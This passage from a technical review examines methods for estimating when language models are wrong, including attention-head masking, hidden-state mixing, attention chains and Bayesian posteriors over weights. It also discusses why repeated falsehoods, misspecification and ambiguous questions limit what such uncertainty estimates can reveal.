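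As they had predicted, the method fails on facts the model recalls from memory. When they removed the passages from the same SQuAD questions, head masking did significantly worse than the plain probability of the answer. On TriviaQA, adding it to confidence and entropy brought no improvement. They attribute this to models storing such facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, while attention heads move information between parts of the text. Masking heads tests whether the model used the passage reliably, but not whether it learned a fact in training.

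Kim and colleagues don't present the spread as a posterior. The deletion rate is fixed, so the earlier objection to dropout applies here. The masks also leave the feed-forward weights unchanged, whereas a posterior over the whole model would include them.

### Mixing late hidden states

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a model's hidden vectors by averaging those from five late layers with random weights that sum to one. It does this several times for each token of a finished answer, and the model's own final layer turns each average into token probabilities. If the late layers agree on the next word, the averages give similar predictions.

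They average the predictions from ten mixtures and compute the entropy of the average. A small network, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, then turns the sequence of entropies into one score for the whole answer. The method needs only one generated answer, so it takes about as long as ordinary entropy and a sixth as long as semantic entropy.

In the tests, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, had to infer people's intentions from social-media videos and shopping data. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers when the inputs matched each other.

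| Score | Social-media videos | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.578 | 0.514 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.496 | 0.525 |
| Agreement between samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Hidden-state mixing | 0.631 | 0.548 |

The gain over plain entropy is 0.053 on videos and 0.034 on shopping, but on shopping no score is far above chance. It's also unclear how much the mixing contributes, because no published ablation removes it. The method also learned from labelled errors, which average entropy and semantic entropy don't use. In a single-run ablation, removing the training objective that ranks errors by severity lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.638.

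The score that Gao and colleagues call epistemic starts from the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, both epistemic and aleatoric. It is therefore high even when all ten mixtures agree that two words are equally likely. Subtracting the aleatoric part would isolate disagreement between layers, not between plausible sets of weights.

### Following attention back through the reasoning

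Li, Qiang and colleagues use attention chains to address the overconfidence that follows written reasoning. Their method starts from the answer and uses attention weights to find up to three earlier tokens that influenced the answer most. It repeats this step from those tokens until it reaches the question. It then keeps at most ten tokens from the chain, choosing those most similar to the answer.

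It then multiplies the probability of the answer by the probabilities of these key tokens. If the model gave the final "12" a probability near 1 but gave an earlier key token, "plus", only 0.6, the product is at most 0.6. The method also replaces one key token at a time with another whose probability was above 0.01, and adds the probabilities of reaching the same answer. This needs about seven sequences on average, which the model can process in parallel.

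The table shows averages over the nine models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Score | GSM8K, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | MATH, AUROC | MATH, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer after the reasoning | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.739 | 0.437 |
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.429 | 0.574 | 0.451 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 |
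| Attention chain | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 |

Attention chains reduced the calibration error considerably but ranked answers no better than the plain probability on GSM8K, and worse on MATH. Multiplying by more probabilities lowers every score, which improves calibration whenever a model is overconfident. Temperature scaling does the same, but the comparison didn't include it. Five samples gave better calibration and ranking but required much more computation.

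Like the fixed-attention rule, the chain also takes the attention weights as given.

### Which comparisons with propagation exist?

The best evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed set of answers. Wieczorek and colleagues compared variance propagation with temperature scaling on such classifiers and found that only their corrected version of variance propagation had a clear advantage. Semantic entropy would add nothing in those tests because the model gives a probability for every possible answer, so one can calculate the entropy exactly instead of approximating it by sampling.

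For language models, the closest comparison is the Llama-3.2-3B experiment of Bergna and colleagues, which didn't involve telling right answers from wrong ones. Malinin and Gales ranked generated translations by quality, but they used ensembles instead of propagating uncertainty through the model.

Recent studies of output-only scores leave Bayesian methods out of their comparisons. Ou and colleagues list 11 Bayesian methods in their survey, including Monte Carlo dropout and two posteriors over low-rank adapters, but none of the 16 scores they tested without reasoning uses a distribution over the weights. Kim and colleagues compared head masking with 17 other scores, none of which samples or propagates a posterior. They discuss TokUR, a 2025 method that approximates a posterior by adding random noise to the attention matrices, but didn't test it. Gao and colleagues' comparison doesn't include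 a Bayesian method either.

A direct test would compare uncertainty propagation, posterior sampling, semantic entropy, temperature-scaled probability and a trained probe on the same set of answers from one model, with similar computation for each method. It would need to report results separately for questions the model reliably gets wrong, because agreement between samples fails on those questions, and so does trained confidence when they are unlike its training data. No published study appears to have done this.

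## Would a correct posterior reveal when a language model is wrong?

A correct posterior over a language model's weights would reveal some errors and miss others. It measures how much the training data leave the weights undetermined, so it is wide where data are scarce. But it can be narrow around a wrong answer if the data clearly support a false statement, or if no setting of the weights can represent the right answer. Even perfect propagation would then produce a small output variance.

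### A falsehood repeated a thousand times

Suppose 1,000 training documents discuss a false claim, and all of them repeat it. Let θ be the probability that a text on the subject states the claim. With a uniform prior, after n of t documents have stated it, the posterior mean of θ is

(1 + n) / (2 + t)

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as the correct answer for coin flips. The table applies this formula to different numbers of documents that all repeat the claim.

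| Documents | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The last row correctly estimates how often texts state the claim, but it is not evidence of whether the claim is true. Each further repetition of the claim still narrows the posterior.

A posterior about the truth needs an assumption about how the truth affects what people write. Suppose the claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 90% of the time. If the 1,000 documents are independent, the odds in favour of the claim are 9¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. If 999 of them copied the first, the odds are 9 to 1, which leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false. Training a model to predict the next token involves no assumption about how accurate the sources are or whether they copied each other, because it scores only how well the model predicts the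 text.

Fine-tuning on answers that people have checked does shift the model from predicting what is written in texts to predicting what is correct. The posterior then measures uncertainty about correctness but, like trained confidence, only for questions close to the checked ones.

### What a trillion tokens leave uncertain

In a regular statistical model, the variance of the standard posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of independent observations. Edeling and Coveney's mean-loss scaling avoids this contraction.

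The posterior contracts unevenly, though. If only three documents mention a fact, the standard deviation in the example is 0.16, even if the model was also trained on a trillion tokens about other things. This is the best reason to expect a pretrained model's posterior to be informative, since large text collections contain many facts that appear only a few times.

The 1/D rule may not hold for neural networks anyway. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that its proof assumes conditions that networks violate, because many different weight settings compute the same function. They also trained small character-level models from different random seeds and measured how much their predictions differed. Beyond about 25 bytes of training text per weight, more text hardly changed the disagreement. An ensemble's members aren't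 true posterior samples, so the posterior might still have narrowed, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's uncertainty from the size of its training set.

### When no setting of the weights is right

Bayes' rule compares the available weight settings with each other, not with the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the model allows only 50% or 60%. If both were equally probable before the flips, then after 200 flips with 140 heads, 60% is about 190,000 times as probable as 50%. The posterior has almost no spread, yet the prediction is wrong by ten percentage points. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

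A language model is misspecified if its network is too small to represent the true distribution of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the resulting error into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it can't. If E is the loss that would remain even with perfect predictions, then

average loss of one model − E = (average loss of one model − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − E)

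The first bracket, the visible part, is the gain from averaging the models' predictions, and it is zero when they all agree. The second bracket, the invisible part, includes every error that the models share.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. In one family of models trained on the same web pages with different random seeds, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. Disagreement between models therefore accounts for a growing share of the error. The size of that share depends on E, which researchers can only estimate. The trend is compatible with Kirsch's 2025 finding that estimated epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) cites that finding as a reason to track uncertainty in an agent's state and outputs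 instead of in its weights.

Methods that stay close to one trained network detect even less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took copies of a partly trained model and finished training them on the same remaining data in different orders. By their fitted curve, copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models. Copies in which only low-rank adapters were trained from a late checkpoint disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies trained from the same checkpoint. A posterior over adapters is therefore likely to miss much of the uncertainty that a posterior over all the weights would include.

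Correctness in this analysis means matching the true distribution of text. A model that repeats a common falsehood exactly as often as people do has no avoidable loss, so the falsehood counts in neither the visible nor the invisible part.

### The cold posterior effect

If the standard posterior described uncertainty about the weights correctly, averaging over it should also give good predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it didn't for two networks. They compared posteriors of the form

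p(w | D)^(1/T)

rescaled to add up to one. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. Setting T to 0.01 is like counting every training example 100 times (and sharpening the prior to match), and it makes a Gaussian posterior ten times narrower. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold.

At T = 1, their image classifier predicted worse than a single network trained the ordinary way. It did much better with T below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 it beat the single network. Cold posteriors also improved its calibration. A film-review classifier did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. As described earlier, Wieczorek and colleagues set the number of examples to 5 million for a dataset of 50,000, which amounts to a T of 0.01.

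Wenzel and colleagues considered inaccurate sampling, a poor prior and a wrong likelihood as possible causes. When they generated artificial data from the model's own prior, small networks did best at T = 1, as theory predicts. This suggests the cause is a mismatch between the model and real data, not a fault in Bayes' rule.

Later work supports that reading. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate but very slow sampler. At T = 1, the film-review classifier beat both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks. In the image classifier, the cold posterior effect disappeared without data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. The paper adds that cooling may still help when test data differ from training data.

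*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that curation, data augmentation or the prior can each produce the cold posterior effect on its own. Curation matters because dataset builders often keep only the examples whose labels they agree on, so each label is more reliable than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the standard posterior underfits, meaning it could fit the data better than it does.

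Augmentation and curation both change how much evidence one training example provides. Copying changes it in the opposite direction, so many web documents provide less evidence than independent ones would. If the 1,000 documents in the earlier example drew on only ten sources, each should count for a hundredth of an observation. The posterior mean would then be 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.08, as for ten documents. Bayes' rule makes this correction only if someone builds the copying into the likelihood. Until then, there is no single "correct" posterior width to propagate.

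### Do language models already update like Bayesians?

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If this learning followed Bayes' rule, one could measure some epistemic uncertainty from the text the model generates, without a posterior over its weights.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this using the martingale property. For data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin flips, the property requires a model's prediction to stay the same on average after the model generates some of the missing data itself, because it has received no new information.

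For example, after 7 heads in 10 flips, the formula above gives a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, for heads. If the model generates a head, the probability rises to 9/13, and if it generates a tail, the probability falls to 8/13. The average is

0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667

A model that moved to 0.75 after a head and 0.60 after a tail would average 0.70. It would have become more confident in heads by treating its own guesses as evidence. Falck and colleagues call such shifts "introspective hallucinations".

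When the property holds, the model's continuations contain its epistemic uncertainty. For a coin, one can have the model generate many long runs of flips and record the share of heads in each. The distribution of these shares is the posterior for the coin's bias.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. After 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent when they generated 100. Small errors add up over long runs. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong, 63% of 100-step runs would contain an error. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task written in words. As the number of observed flips grew, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian model's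 would.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the exact property fails and measure how much this worsens the predictions. With 256 observations in the prompt, two Qwen2.5 models lost only 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction compared with the Bayesian answer when there were two possible outcomes, and 0.022 to 0.039 bits when there were four.

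That is a good defence of the model's predictions but a weak defence of its uncertainty. After 256 flips of a fair coin, the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.03, so a model can predict the next flip well while almost ignoring its epistemic uncertainty. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) also shows that posteriors with different shapes can give identical predictions, so it recovers the posterior from generated continuations. This worked well for a small transformer trained only on coin flips: after 5 heads in 32 flips, the spread of its continuations closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

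Training a model for this purpose doesn't guarantee this result. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The models' choices changed when the researchers rearranged a history without changing its evidence. The versions that could generate their own data also failed the martingale test, even when their decisions were about as good as a Bayesian method's.

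The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most deviations to poor starting beliefs rather than faulty updating. Samanta and colleagues found faults in the updating too. They showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary text, so researchers can't tell Bayesian updating from a learned shortcut there.

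These tests examine the posterior over the coin or task in the prompt, not over the weights. Even perfect updating on the prompt would not correct the repeated falsehood unless the prompt contained evidence against it.

### Can the two uncertainties be separated in language?

The usual entropy formula measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between weight settings, so it counts an error they all share as aleatoric. Suppose every plausible setting gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.69 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. But the true distribution's entropy is only 0.33 nats, so a better model could remove the other 0.37.

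Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore define epistemic uncertainty as everything a better model could remove, provided the model is calibrated. This definition is more complete but hard to apply to a new question, because the true probabilities are unknown. For individual passages, they had to use a separate model as a stand-in for the truth, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the smaller Qwen models.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, go further and consider what the user or the system could do to reduce the uncertainty. If someone asks "When was the treaty signed?" without naming the treaty, every plausible setting of the weights may spread probability over the same several dates. The entropy formula then counts this uncertainty as aleatoric. No amount of training text would remove it, but asking which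 treaty the person means would.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what new information could arrive, as well as on which models are under consideration. For a posterior over weights, the epistemic part measures only how much a prediction could change if the same network were trained on more data of the same kind. That is useful for deciding what data to collect, but less useful for deciding whether to ask the user a question, and it can't show whether the training text was true.

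*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* shows the practical difficulty of separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Its method is valid only if the model updates on its prompt as a Bayesian would, so it encourages predictions that don't depend on the order of the examples and filters out generated data that violate the assumption.

### Where data are scarce

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for Bayesian methods in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They open with an example from January 2024, in which two models were asked whether "osmium tetroxide" is the name of a molecule that is in fact sulphuric acid. Bing Chat answered yes with 100% confidence and Llama-2-70B with 90%. They argue that Bayesian methods could reduce such overconfidence, help a system defer to an expert and identify which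 new examples are most worth labelling.

The example shows why we need to know when a model may be wrong, but not whether a Bayesian treatment would tell us, since they didn't test a Bayesian model on the question. A posterior would help if plausible weight settings gave different answers about the molecule, as they might if few training texts used this notation for it.

Their argument is strongest for fine-tuning, where datasets are often small. Laurence Aitchison, a critic of Bayesian pretraining, also saw more room for Bayesian methods there, for example with low-rank adapters. At a 2024 seminar reported by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, he argued that ordinary training is already equivalent to Bayesian averaging as long as the model sees each example only once, in which case overfitting isn't a concern. But this argument is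 about how well the model predicts on average. A single pass through the data can still leave a rare fact poorly learned, and the average loss won't show which one.

In the seminar's debate on whether Bayes' theorem is "broken" for large models, one side argued that neural networks have no clearly defined priors and that simpler methods are more efficient. The other side blamed the implementations rather than the theorem. Participants agreed that other methods can sometimes measure uncertainty as well as Bayesian ones. They saw a Bayesian model's ability to take in new data without complete retraining as a more distinctive benefit.

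On unfamiliar inputs, the measured gains come mostly from ensembles. As described earlier, disagreement between translation models detected French sentences that total uncertainty missed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. In the larger public models, disagreement was also a better predictor than a single model's entropy of where a model fell short of its reference. Most ensembles predicted ordinary text less well than one larger model with the same budget, but some did better on specialised material.

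Papamarkou and colleagues also propose addressing misspecification by averaging over different network designs. This helps if the designs make different mistakes, but it won't expose a falsehood that all of them learned from the same text. They also concede that it is still an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can beat an ensemble. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026), which argues for sampling from the posterior in smaller networks, calls the exact benefits for open-ended text generation "still unclear".

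The two sides mostly discuss different errors. The defenders' argument covers the first three rows of the table, and the objections cover the rest.

| Cause of the error | Would a correct posterior be wide? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few training documents mention the fact | Yes | Finding more documents |
| The fine-tuning set is small | Yes, for the fine-tuned weights | Labelling more examples |
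| The input is of an unfamiliar kind | Usually, if it relies on poorly determined weights | Training on similar inputs |
| Many documents repeat a falsehood | No | Checking a reliable source |
| No setting of the weights can represent the answer | No | Using a larger or different model |
| The question has several meanings | No, the uncertainty is aleatoric | Asking the user |

None of these papers measures how a language model's errors divide among the six causes, so we don't know what share of those errors even a perfect posterior could reveal.
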